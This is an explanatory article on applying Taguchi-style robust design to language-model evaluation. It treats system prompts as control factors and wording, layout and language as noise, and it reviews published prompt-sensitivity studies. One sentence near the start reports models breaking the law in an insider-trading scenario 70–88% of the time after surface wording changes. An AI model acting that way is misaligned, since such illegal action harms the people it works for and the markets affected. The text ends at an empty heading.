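# Robust design experiments for measuring how language models behave when prompts vary

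## What is robust design, and why apply it to language models?

Robust design is a way of planning experiments to make a product work well under conditions its designer cannot control. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi developed it for manufacturing. An experimenter varies both the things a designer can set, such as the temperature of a furnace, and the things that will vary in use, such as the weather or the customer's habits. The experimenter then looks for a furnace temperature at which the product works in any weather.

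Language models raise a similar problem. Evaluators usually test a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items. Each item is part of a prompt, the whole text the model receives, including any instructions from the developer. The score is typically the share of items the model gets right, or the share on which it behaves in a particular way, such as refusing. Many evaluations present each item in only one wording, language and layout. Users write prompts in many different wordings, languages and layouts, and a score from one combination may not hold for the others.

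Studies disagree about how much prompt variation matters. *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior* tested several models on an insider-trading scenario, and three of them went from never breaking the law to breaking it 70–88% of the time after changes to surface wording and format. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports effect sizes below 0.005 for prompt variation and for the number of worked examples in the prompt, on a scale where 1 means the factor explains all the variation in results. The tasks and models differ, so both results could be right.

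### The vocabulary of a designed experiment

Statisticians call a condition that an experimenter varies on purpose a factor, and the values it takes its levels. Language could be a factor with the levels English and Swahili. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of whatever the user types, could be another: say a short version A, and a version B that tells the model to restate the question before answering. Two factors at two levels make four combinations, or cells. Suppose an evaluator runs the same items in all four and gets these percentages of right answers (the figures are invented):

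| System prompt | English | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| Average | 89 | 77 | 83 |

The main effect of a factor is the change in the average result when that factor moves from one level to the other. Switching from English to Swahili lowers the average score by 12 points, and switching from A to B raises it by 6. The two factors also interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The language gap is 20 points under A but only 4 under B. An evaluator who tested only in English would have chosen A, even though B scores higher on average.

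In Taguchi's terms, the system prompt is a control factor because the developer sets it, and the language is a noise factor because the user chooses it. "Noise" here means outside the developer's control, not random. The shrinking language gap is a control-by-noise interaction, and robust design depends on finding such interactions.

Three habits keep such a comparison honest. One is to give every cell the same items, so that no cell gets an easier test.

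Another is replication, or running the same item in the same cell more than once, because a model can answer an identical prompt differently each time. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment with eight responses from a DeepSeek model per prompt cell, at a temperature of 0.6 (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Replication applies to training as well. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) covers 16 combinations of five on-or-off training ingredients, each trained twice from different random seeds. Without the repeats, a researcher could not tell a small effect from random variation between runs.

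The last is randomisation, which means running the cells in random order. If an evaluator ran all the English cells on Monday and all the Swahili cells on Friday, and the provider updated the model on Wednesday, any change caused by the update would look like an effect of language.

### Taguchi's idea of quality

Most of that vocabulary comes not from Taguchi but from Ronald Fisher, the British statistician whose agricultural trials in the 1920s compared the average yields of different treatments. In that tradition, a good design keeps nuisances such as differences in soil from distorting the comparison. Taguchi wanted to include the nuisances in the experiment and study them. *Leverage Taguchi Methods for Building Robust Agentic AI Systems*, an article by the analytics vendor C5i, dates the start of this work to the 1950s, during Japan's post-war industrial recovery. Western engineers heard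 little of it until the early 1980s, according to *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, by Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues. The paper adds that the American Supplier Institute coined the name "Taguchi methods", which Taguchi did not much like.

Behind the method is a view of what poor quality costs. A factory traditionally accepts any part inside its specification and rejects any part outside. Maghsoodloo and colleagues give the example of a resistor that should measure 5 ohms, with a tolerance of 0.10 either way. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 fails, though no customer could tell them apart. Taguchi replaced the cliff edge with a smooth curve:

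L(y) = k(y − T)²

Here y is the measured value, T is the target, and k converts squared distance into money. If a resistor at the edge of the tolerance costs society 30 cents, then 0.30 = k × 0.10², so k is $30 per squared ohm. A resistor half as far from the target costs a quarter as much.

The expected loss per unit is k[σ² + (µ − T)²], where µ is the mean of the units and σ² is their variance. A process therefore loses money if its mean is off target, and even with the mean exactly on target, it loses money if the units vary.

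Applied to language models, this formula can separate two systems that have the same average score. Suppose two system prompts both average 80% over three wordings of the same items, but one scores 78, 80 and 82 while the other scores 60, 80 and 100. With a target of 100 and k set to 1, their expected losses are about 403 and 667, whereas an ordinary leaderboard would show a tie. Whether loss grows with the square of the shortfall is a judgment, and evaluations have no repair costs against which to calibrate k. Still, there is a decent argument for penalising spread, because someone who always writes in the same language or the same clumsy style doesn't experience the average. If the system scores 60% on prompts written that way, that is the accuracy they get.

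A high average can matter more than low spread, though. Where more is always better, as with the strength of a cable, Taguchi used L(y) = k/y² instead. Maghsoodloo and colleagues compare two small samples of cable against a minimum strength of 1.4 (in thousands of pounds per square inch). In one sample, every cable is between 1.5 and 1.7. The other runs from 1.9 to 7.9, and its variance is about 860 times as large. Its loss is still much lower, roughly $1,091 per cable against $3,759, because even its weakest cable is stronger than the best cable in the first sample. More is also better for accuracy, so a model that gets 30% right in every language is undesirable even though it is very consistent.

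Taguchi divided the work of design into three stages:

- System design settles the basic concept. For a language-model product, that might mean choosing the model and deciding whether it can search documents.
- Parameter design sets the values of the control factors so that the noise does less harm. The system prompt and the reasoning effort belong here.
- Tolerance design narrows the variation itself, usually at a cost, for instance by buying components of a tighter grade. A developer might make users fill in a form instead of typing freely.

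People usually mean parameter design when they say "robust design". It is attractive because changing a setting is often cheap. Georgia Tech's *Unit 8*, a set of course slides, approximates the variance of a result y that depends on several inputs: σ² ≈ Σ (slope of y in input i)² × σᵢ². Tolerance design reduces the input variances, σᵢ², whereas parameter design instead moves the settings to a region where the slopes are flatter.

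### Growing even layers of silicon

A standard example comes from AT&T, whose engineers wanted to grow layers on silicon wafers to a uniform thickness of about 14.5 micrometres. The wafers sat on a rotating holder, and the thickness of the layer depended on the wafer's position. Position was therefore a noise factor, but an unusual one, because the factory had to fill the holder and so every batch included every position.

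The experiment had eight control factors, each at two levels, including the method of rotation, the deposition time and the position of a nozzle. The engineers tested 16 combinations of these levels. The two noise factors were location (top or bottom of the holder) and facet (which of its four faces), which gave eight positions. The engineers recorded a thickness at each position for every combination, giving 128 measurements.

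Two of those rows show what the noise factors add. Their settings gave nearly the same average thickness, 14.79 and 14.86 micrometres, but the standard deviation across the eight positions was about 0.60 under one and 0.14 under the other. Under the setting with more variation, layers at the top of the holder were more than a micrometre thicker than layers at the bottom.

In the analysis, nozzle position accounted for most of this. In the equation that Georgia Tech's slides fit to the data, the gap between top and bottom is about 1.14 micrometres with the nozzle in position 2 and 0.18 with it in position 6. Continuous rotation also gave more even layers than oscillating rotation. Deposition time clearly affected the average thickness but had no significant effect on the spread. This allowed a two-step procedure of choosing the nozzle position and rotation for evenness, then adjusting the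 time until the average reached 14.5 micrometres.

The slides report a resulting 37% reduction in the standard deviation of thickness. They don't show how that number was calculated or include a confirmation run at the new settings, and the fitted equation alone suggests a larger reduction, so the 37% is best treated as a prediction. The nozzle effect itself is clear in the raw data.

The same slides also cover a leaf spring experiment in which the two-step procedure failed. After the engineers had chosen the most consistent setting, they could have reached the target height of 8 inches only by pushing two other factors far beyond the range they had tested. This problem is more likely with language models than with silicon, because no setting raises accuracy at will. For results where more is better, Georgia Tech reverses the order, first raising the average and then reducing the spread with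 factors that don't affect the average.

### How a setting can cancel a noise effect

The nozzle did nothing to make the top and bottom of the holder more alike. It changed how much the difference mattered. Georgia Tech writes the general case as

y = µ + αx₁ + βz + γx₂z + ε

where y is the result, µ the overall average, x₁ and x₂ two control factors, z a noise factor, and ε the random variation left over. Each factor takes the value −1 at one level and +1 at the other. Collecting the terms in z gives

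y = µ + αx₁ + (β + γx₂)z + ε

The designer cannot choose z but can choose x₂, which determines the number β + γx₂ that multiplies z. If some available value of x₂ makes that number zero, the noise factor z still varies but no longer affects the result. The factor x₁ only shifts the average, as deposition time did.

The invented table of scores works the same way, except that one factor, the system prompt (x), takes the place of both x₁ and x₂. If we code prompt A as x = −1 and B as x = +1, and English as z = −1 and Swahili as z = +1, the four scores fit y = 83 + 3x − 6z + 4xz exactly. The multiplier on language is −6 + 4x, which is −10 under prompt A and −2 under prompt B. If half the users write in each language, the variance that language causes in the score is the square of the multiplier, which is 100 under A and 4 under B. Engineers call this the transmitted variance.

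If γ is zero for every control factor an evaluator can think of, language causes the same 12-point loss under every setting, and the experiment measures that loss without finding a way to reduce it. The evaluator could still narrow the noise, say by translating every message into English before the model sees it, but translation adds its own costs and errors. The choice of x₂ in this equation also has no effect on ε, which for a language model includes variation in its answers to the same prompt.

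Language models suit robust design better than factories do in one respect, because their noise factors are easier to control. A noise factor varies in normal use but must be held constant during an experiment. A factory needs a climate chamber to control the weather, while an evaluator can control the user's language by translating the prompt, and can test the same item in a dozen forms in an afternoon.

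### An accepted aim and disputed techniques

Statisticians have largely accepted Taguchi's aim. Textbooks now routinely cover varying the noise on purpose to find settings that reduce its effect, and Georgia Tech teaches it. His specific techniques were more controversial. Maghsoodloo and colleagues count at least 100 articles in Western journals over 20 years, some very supportive and others critical. They also point out that almost half of his orthogonal arrays, the ready-made tables of factor settings he recommended, were classical designs that other statisticians had already worked out. In their view, he made those designs more convenient by giving engineers tables they could use directly.

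The main complaints about Taguchi's techniques concern his signal-to-noise ratio, a single score that mixes average and spread, which Georgia Tech advises using "sparingly". Critics also object that his small tables cannot detect interactions among the control factors, and that his designs can require too many runs. None of these complaints applies to the equation above, so an evaluator can use the idea without adopting his techniques.

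### Has anyone done this with a language model?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that applies robust design in full to a language model, by running a table of control factors against a table of noise factors and then picking the settings under which the noise matters least.

*Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure* (2022) describes a small example of a full robust design experiment. Six control factors go into a table of eight rows, three noise factors go into a table of four, and the experimenter runs every row of the first table with every row of the second. The resulting 32 combinations are enough to estimate all 18 control-by-noise interactions. Existing studies of language models each have some of these parts.

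An article by C5i proposes tuning a customer-support agent with L9, a nine-row array that covers four factors at three levels each: temperature, prompt style, maximum answer length, and how often to retry. The company running the agent controls all four. The plan includes no noise, since nothing in it varies how customers write. The recommended settings are more or less the ones with the best average accuracy, in figures that C5i offers only as an illustration.

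A study by Ray Fatahi of Caerus Molecular Diagnostics comes closest to a real Taguchi study, and also used an L9 array. It varied four factors of a decision pipeline in nine trials, instead of the 81 needed to test every combination, and measured how often the model's verdict on a case stayed the same. These stability scores helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones on 50 governance decisions derived from statutes. The chance that a right verdict scored higher than a wrong one was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On 50 loosely structured ethical scenarios, the chance was 0.43, so the scores were not useful there.

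The more interesting result for robust design is that deliberately changing the conditions revealed instability that repetition alone missed. When Fatahi only repeated the questions at a higher temperature, all 100 decisions were consistent. The samples are small, the two sets of cases differ in subject as well as structure, and stability profiles did not carry over among three models of around seven billion parameters. The abstract describes a single table of nine trials, with no separate table for noise, so Fatahi diagnosed instability without searching for a setting that reduces it.

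The DeepSeek experiment in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* comes closer in form. It used orthogonal arrays and treated two of its four factors, prompt length and the precision of the model's persona, as context rather than as part of the decision. But the platform writes the prompt, so it controls both factors. The experiment separated them to keep them from distorting the comparison of the other two, which is how Fisher treated nuisance factors, not how Taguchi did.

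*TempPerturb-Eval* (Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab, 2025) studied systems that fetch documents and pass them to a model along with the user's question. It tested each model temperature with each of three kinds of damage to the documents' text. Temperature is a control factor and damaged text is noise, so this is in effect a robust design experiment with one control factor, although the paper does not present it as one. The experiment can show whether some temperature makes the damage matter less. It did not use Taguchi's tables, which are designed to test several control factors at once, and a developer has many more settings to choose than temperature.

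## What do existing prompt-sensitivity studies show, and what do they leave out?

A prompt-sensitivity study changes a prompt in ways that shouldn't alter the right answer, then measures how much the model's results change anyway. One of the first large ones, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), varied only the formatting. It used a small grammar to generate layouts of the same question with different capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels, and tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The gap between the best and worst layout, called the spread, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 differed by at least two points in one layout,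 there was a 14% chance that another layout reversed the result by at least two points.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied the wording of instructions in *State of What Art?*. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept about 200 per task. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% on average and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%. The ranking of models also changed with the wording. On a scale where 1 means that the models rank identically under every wording, only two of the 25 tasks scored above 0.85.

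They advised choosing a measure according to its use. Someone comparing models in general might want the average score across wordings, while someone building a single product might want each model's score with its best wording, because they can pick the wording. In Taguchi's terms, wording is a noise factor for the first person and a control factor for the second.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) crossed wording with layout, which neither of those studies did, and also varied three other factors. It combined 13 phrasings, 7 separators, 6 ways of labelling the options, 6 orders for the options, and either no worked examples or five, giving 6,552 versions of each item. Five small open models answered 7,800 items in these versions, producing about 250 million answers. Running them on a commercial cloud service would have cost more than $25,000.

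The accuracy of one model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage. Some of that range may have little to do with formatting, because one of the option orders always puts the right answer first. A model that tends to choose the first option would score extremely well there without understanding the passage. Averages over all the other factors are more informative, and on that measure Mistral's accuracy still differed by 8 points between phrasings.

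### Brittlebench

The broadest recent study comes from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Both commercial models had newer successors by the time of the October 2026 version. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The researchers made 15 kinds of change to the prompts, in four families:

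- Word-level changes add typos, remove common words such as "the", insert extra spaces, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question in one of three ways, using GPT-4o.

They checked that the riskiest changes almost never removed information needed for the answer. The table shows the largest drop within each family for some of the models, in percentage points. The drops are averaged over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

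| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The drop of up to about 21% reported in the abstract is the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy halved when the prompt had quotation marks around it. That figure is a poor guide to the other models. Paraphrasing, which most people mean when they worry about wording, made little difference to any model except GPT-5.

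A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counts as an altered ranking, though it leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order (1 means an identical order). The average correlation ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks, which reordered the list substantially, to 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, which barely changed it.

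Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found much steadier rankings when they gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question. Rankings on the original and paraphrased questions agreed closely, with Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the models' accuracy ranged from near guessing to 87%, which makes their order hard to change, and the researchers varied the prompts only by paraphrasing. Rankings are probably safe for models whose scores are far apart, but not for those within a few points of each other.

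### Items that flip while the average stays put

Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers is due to the items and how much to the prompts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item, and P the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the item variance, which is large when the model nearly always gets some items right and others wrong. The second is the prompt variance, which is large when the model gets the same item right in some versions of the prompt and wrong in others. If a model gets an item right in a share p of versions, that item contributes p(1 − p) to the prompt variance, which is zero if the model always gets the item right or always gets it wrong. A model's "brittleness" is the prompt variance divided by the total variance.

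An invented example with four items and four wordings shows what this measures:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.156 is item variance and 0.094 is prompt variance, so the brittleness is about 38%. Yet all four wordings have the same score, because the flips on items B and C cancel out.

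In Brittlebench, brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures don't mean that average scores shift by nearly that much. They may be compatible with the effect sizes below 0.005 in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, if those effect sizes measure changes in the average.

The formula has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. A full account needs a third term for the model's randomness from one run to the next:

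E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

where R is the run. Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once per version, so they could not estimate the third term, and any such randomness ends up in the prompt variance. They assume it is small, because they ran the models with little or no randomness where they could, and they call their prompt variance an upper bound. In the invented table, item B might simply be a question that the model gets right three times in four whatever the wording. Only repeated runs could show the difference.

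The result also depends on the choice of prompt changes. According to the paper, a more aggressive set would automatically raise the prompt variance. The "half the variance" figure therefore applies to these models under these 15 changes, and the share under real users' prompts could be higher or lower.

### How much is due to the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a right answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

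Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.) For the four open models, the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking of those four models remained unreliable.

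On the multiple-choice tests, the comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored. The conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, whereas the judge read the model's written answer. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model write. Still, the results on the mathematics benchmark MATH support the argument about scoring. The conventional program there recognises equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was about 0.96 with either method.

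Brittlebench shows signs of the same problem, even though its models wrote out their answers. The scoring program accepted an option only if it was inside a special tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, whereas random guessing would score 25% on four-option questions. The model was probably failing to put its answer inside the tag.

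Typos, missing common words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.1 points on average in the main results. They lowered it by 2.8 points in a separate analysis that left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer. The two analyses also pool the benchmarks differently, so extraction may explain only part of the gap. Users might still count some extraction failures as real errors, because another program that has to read the model's output needs the answer in the right place.

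Better scoring does not remove all of the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of questions overall, and on only 52% for GPQA. They take this as evidence that templates hardly matter, but the verdict still changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions, under settings meant to make the model's output deterministic. Like items B and C above, these changes mostly cancel out in the average, but they still matter to a person who asks one question in one wording.

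### Changing one thing at a time

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), Salinas and Morstatter compared a baseline prompt with versions that each changed one thing. Adding a space at the beginning or end changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's predictions. Most of Brittlebench works the same way. Statisticians call this one-factor-at-a-time testing, and it has two well-known weaknesses.

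Testing one change at a time cannot detect interactions, which matter because real prompts often contain several oddities at once. Suppose a model scores 90% on the baseline prompt, 86% with typos and 84% with quotation marks. Adding the two losses predicts 80% with both changes, but the real figure could be 60%, and only testing them together would reveal it. Romanou and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Qwen3 8B on MMLU with pairs of changes. Some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order in which the changes were applied also mattered.

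One-factor-at-a-time testing also wastes runs. With three changes, each either present or absent, and a budget of eight runs over the same items, a one-at-a-time plan has four cells (the baseline and three single changes) with two runs in each, so it compares two runs with two to estimate each effect. A full factorial plan runs each of the eight combinations once. Every change is present in four runs and absent in four, so each effect compares four runs with four. If a single run has variance σ², the estimated effect has variance σ² under the first plan and σ²/2 under the second. The one-at-a-time plan would need 16 runs to match that lower variance.

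In DOVE, Habba and colleagues simulated a developer who wants the best prompt but can test only some of the possible ones. Choosing the level with the best average for each factor separately worked better than picking the best single prompt seen so far, a strategy that became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. A single prompt can score high by luck, while a level's average draws on every prompt that used it.

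The choice of baseline can also distort results. Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of their 34 models did better on the original wording of MMLU than on typical paraphrases. They suspect that some models had seen the published questions in training, but their evidence is a weak link with the age of the benchmark, which is not statistically significant. If they are right, comparing each change with the published wording measures the loss of familiar text as well as the effect of the change.

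In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions using five strategies: paraphrasing, adding unrelated background, changing the style, adding ambiguity, and adding typos. They call the strategies "orthogonal" because they shift the text's embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, in different directions. The average cosine similarity between the shifts was 0.22, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. In an orthogonal experimental design, every pair of factors shows each combination of levels equally often. Xie and colleagues instead ran a one-at-a-time study, applying only one strategy to each rewrite. Two of the strategies also make the task harder or less clear, so a worse answer isn't necessarily a sign of instability.

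Sclar and colleagues deserve credit for using a grammar that varies several layout features together, as do Habba and colleagues for crossing five factors completely in DOVE. The drawback of complete crossing is the number of answers it requires, since one more factor with six levels would have multiplied DOVE's 250 million answers by six.

### Convenient prompts and single runs

Most of these studies use prompts that were easy to produce. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases for Mizrahi and colleagues, GPT-4o those in Brittlebench and *Flaw or Artifact?*, and GPT-4o mini those for Lunardi and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardise text when rewriting it, which could make the question easier for another language model and might explain why paraphrasing looks so harmless in their table. Their typos may be harsher than real ones, because by default each word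 has a 50% chance of being altered. If one family of changes is gentler than anything users do and another is rougher, we can learn little by comparing them about which matters more in use.

Cost also limits the number of prompts. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used only three versions of each prompt on two benchmarks because of the price of OpenAI's service. The large, hand-checked collection of Mizrahi and colleagues is better, but how well it represents what people type is also unknown. Drawing prompts at random from real use is a different approach and needs its own statistical methods.

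Even fewer studies repeat their measurements. Xie and colleagues generated one response to each of their 132,000 prompts and had one model grade it once, so their measure of sensitivity includes randomness from both generation and grading. Hua, Lunardi and their colleagues set the models to choose the most likely output every time. This removes most of the randomness, but many products don't use this setting.

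Ignoring randomness can greatly exaggerate the effect of wording. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time whatever the wording, the chance that it gets all of 12 wordings right, with one run each, is 0.9¹², or 28%. The other 72% of such questions would wrongly seem to depend on the wording.

### Why the range grows with the number of prompts

Sclar and colleagues report the range in scores between the best and worst prompts, and Brittlebench reports the drop to the worst prompt in its main table. Both measures are easy to understand, but they depend on how many prompts the researchers tried, because an extra prompt can widen the range but never narrow it.

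Suppose that a model's scores on different wordings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected range is then:

| Wordings tried | Expected range (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 |

The model is equally sensitive in every row, but a research group that could afford to test more layouts would report a bigger number. Sclar and colleagues describe their own median of 7.5 points as a lower bound because it comes from only ten layouts.

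Other measures have the same property, though it is less obvious. Lunardi and colleagues measured the share of questions for which a model gave the same answer to every version. The share fell each time they added a paraphrase, which they interpret as growing confusion. But once a model has given two different answers to a question, further paraphrases cannot make its answers unanimous, so the share can never rise and the informative figure is how fast it falls.

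In Brittlebench, the word-level family contains six kinds of change and the other families contain three each. The worst of six will tend to be worse than the worst of three even if all the changes are equally harmful. This probably isn't the main reason word-level changes look bad, because several of them were clearly harmful on their own. But the worst case can give the wrong impression of a whole family. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst kind of padding was quotation marks, which lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Added spaces and line breaks raised accuracy, and the three kinds of padding together raised it by an average of 0.2 points.

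The range and the worst case make sense if the list of levels is fixed and complete. For example, a company that supports eight languages has good reason to ask which one scores worst. For an open-ended factor such as wording, the standard deviation, which Hua and colleagues use, is better because its expected value hardly changes with the number of prompts. An evaluator who cares about bad cases could report a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of wordings exceed, although estimating it well takes many wordings.

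In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) also avoid the range. They measured how far each response departs from the response to the original prompt, then took the root mean square over all variations of that prompt. They tested 11 models with variations in politeness, surface noise and sentence structure. For each model, they examined four aspects of behaviour: the text of its responses, its confidence, its internal activations, and how much it copied the prompt's style. No model was stable on all four, and the ranking of models depended on the dataset. Because the comparison is made item by item, flips cannot cancel out. But a response can differ from the original and be just as good, and some of their text measures count any change of words as instability. They also used only 16 prompts per dataset.

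### The missing control factor

Most of these studies vary the noise and hold everything else fixed, so they can show a developer that typos lower a model's score by 7 points but not what to do about it. A few also compare settings, which gives some evidence of control-by-noise interactions.

Larger models seem somewhat less sensitive to prompt changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in those fine-tuned on example responses, and in those that use the whole network for every word instead of routing it to specialised parts. (The "interactions" in the title are between words in the input, such as "green" and "hand" in the idiom for a beginner, not between experimental factors.) The pattern in Brittlebench is less regular. Averaged over the four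 families, the worst-case drop was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70-billion version, but it was higher for Qwen3 8B than for Qwen3 4B.

Studies conflict on whether worked examples make models less sensitive to prompt changes. Habba and colleagues found that adding five examples to the prompt made accuracy less variable, though sometimes only slightly, and Qin and colleagues also found lower sensitivity with examples. In Brittlebench, typos lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 7.5 points without examples and 6.2 with them, but for Qwen3 32B, adding examples increased the drop from 7.5 points to 18.3. Developers would have to test whether examples help their own model.

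Asking models to reason step by step has had small effects on prompt sensitivity. In Romanou and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.5, changing the prompts lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss by 0.4 percentage points. With nearly 250,000 answers, this difference was statistically significant, but few developers would pay for the extra text to get it. When Lunardi and colleagues had models reason five times and took the majority answer, the answers became about 7% less consistent across paraphrases.

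Xie and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their agent rewrites the user's prompt with technical terms and explicit instructions before it reaches the main model, and this reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. The agent makes both kinds of edit together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Romanou and colleagues ran every open-weight model in their study with and without worked examples, so a developer can see how model size and examples combine. None of these studies tested all combinations of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, or of either one and a prompt rewriter. A developer therefore cannot tell from the published results whether worked examples make step-by-step reasoning unnecessary, or whether a prompt rewriter removes typos whose effects the examples would otherwise worsen.

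## Which conditions count as control factors and which as noise?

Before the first run, the experimenter must decide which conditions are control factors and which are noise, because this can't be determined from any experimental design. The design is then used to estimate the effects. In the example from *Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure*, the experimenter has to choose which six factors go in one table and which three go in the other, and the arithmetic would work just as well if some of them changed places.

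The invented scores for two system prompts in English and Swahili show how much depends on this choice. They fit y = 83 + 3x − 6z + 4xz, where x is the system prompt and z is the language. A developer who writes the system prompt treats language as noise, and finds that it matters less under prompt B. But suppose the evaluator works for a model provider whose business customers write their own system prompts. The system prompt is then noise, and collecting the terms in x gives

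y = 83 − 6z + (3 + 4z)x

The multiplier on the system prompt is −1 in English and 7 in Swahili, so the variance it transmits is 1 in English and 49 in Swahili. The provider learns from the same four numbers that customers' system prompts have little effect in English and a large effect in Swahili.

Some conditions are neither control nor noise, because the right response should change with them. Minitab's *Control factors and noise factors*, a help page for statistical software, uses the term "signal factor" for a condition that the user sets to change the result. Its example is a brake pedal. A car should slow down more when the driver presses harder, so there is no reason to look for the best pedal position or for a car that ignores the pedal. For a language model, the user's request is a signal factor. Giving the same reply to "summarise this in a sentence" and "summarise this in a page"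 would be a fault and should not count as robustness.

So an experimenter needs to ask who sets a condition in use, and whether the right response depends on it.

### How the purpose changes the roles

A developer tuning a product can set the system prompt and the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), so both are control factors. The model may also be one if the developer hasn't chosen it yet.

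When the purpose is to compare models, the model is the control factor, but the results describe each model at the settings it ran with. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save compute, so their results may not hold for GPT-5 at a higher reasoning effort.

Someone who only wants to describe one model has no control factors, as in most of the existing studies of prompt sensitivity.

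| Condition | Tuning a product | Comparing models | Describing one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Control | Fixed, or noise | Fixed, or noise |
| Reasoning effort | Control | Fixed for each model | Fixed |
| Model | Fixed, or control | Control | Fixed |
| User's wording and layout | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| User's language | Noise | Noise, or reported separately | Noise, or reported separately |

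A study's purpose can change its conclusion even when the data stay the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which three language models grade written English using four versions of the instructions. The reliability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, is 0.93 if the three models stand for capable models in general and 0.98 if they are the only ones anyone will use. The higher figure is legitimate only for claims about those three models.

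### A factor list from defence testing

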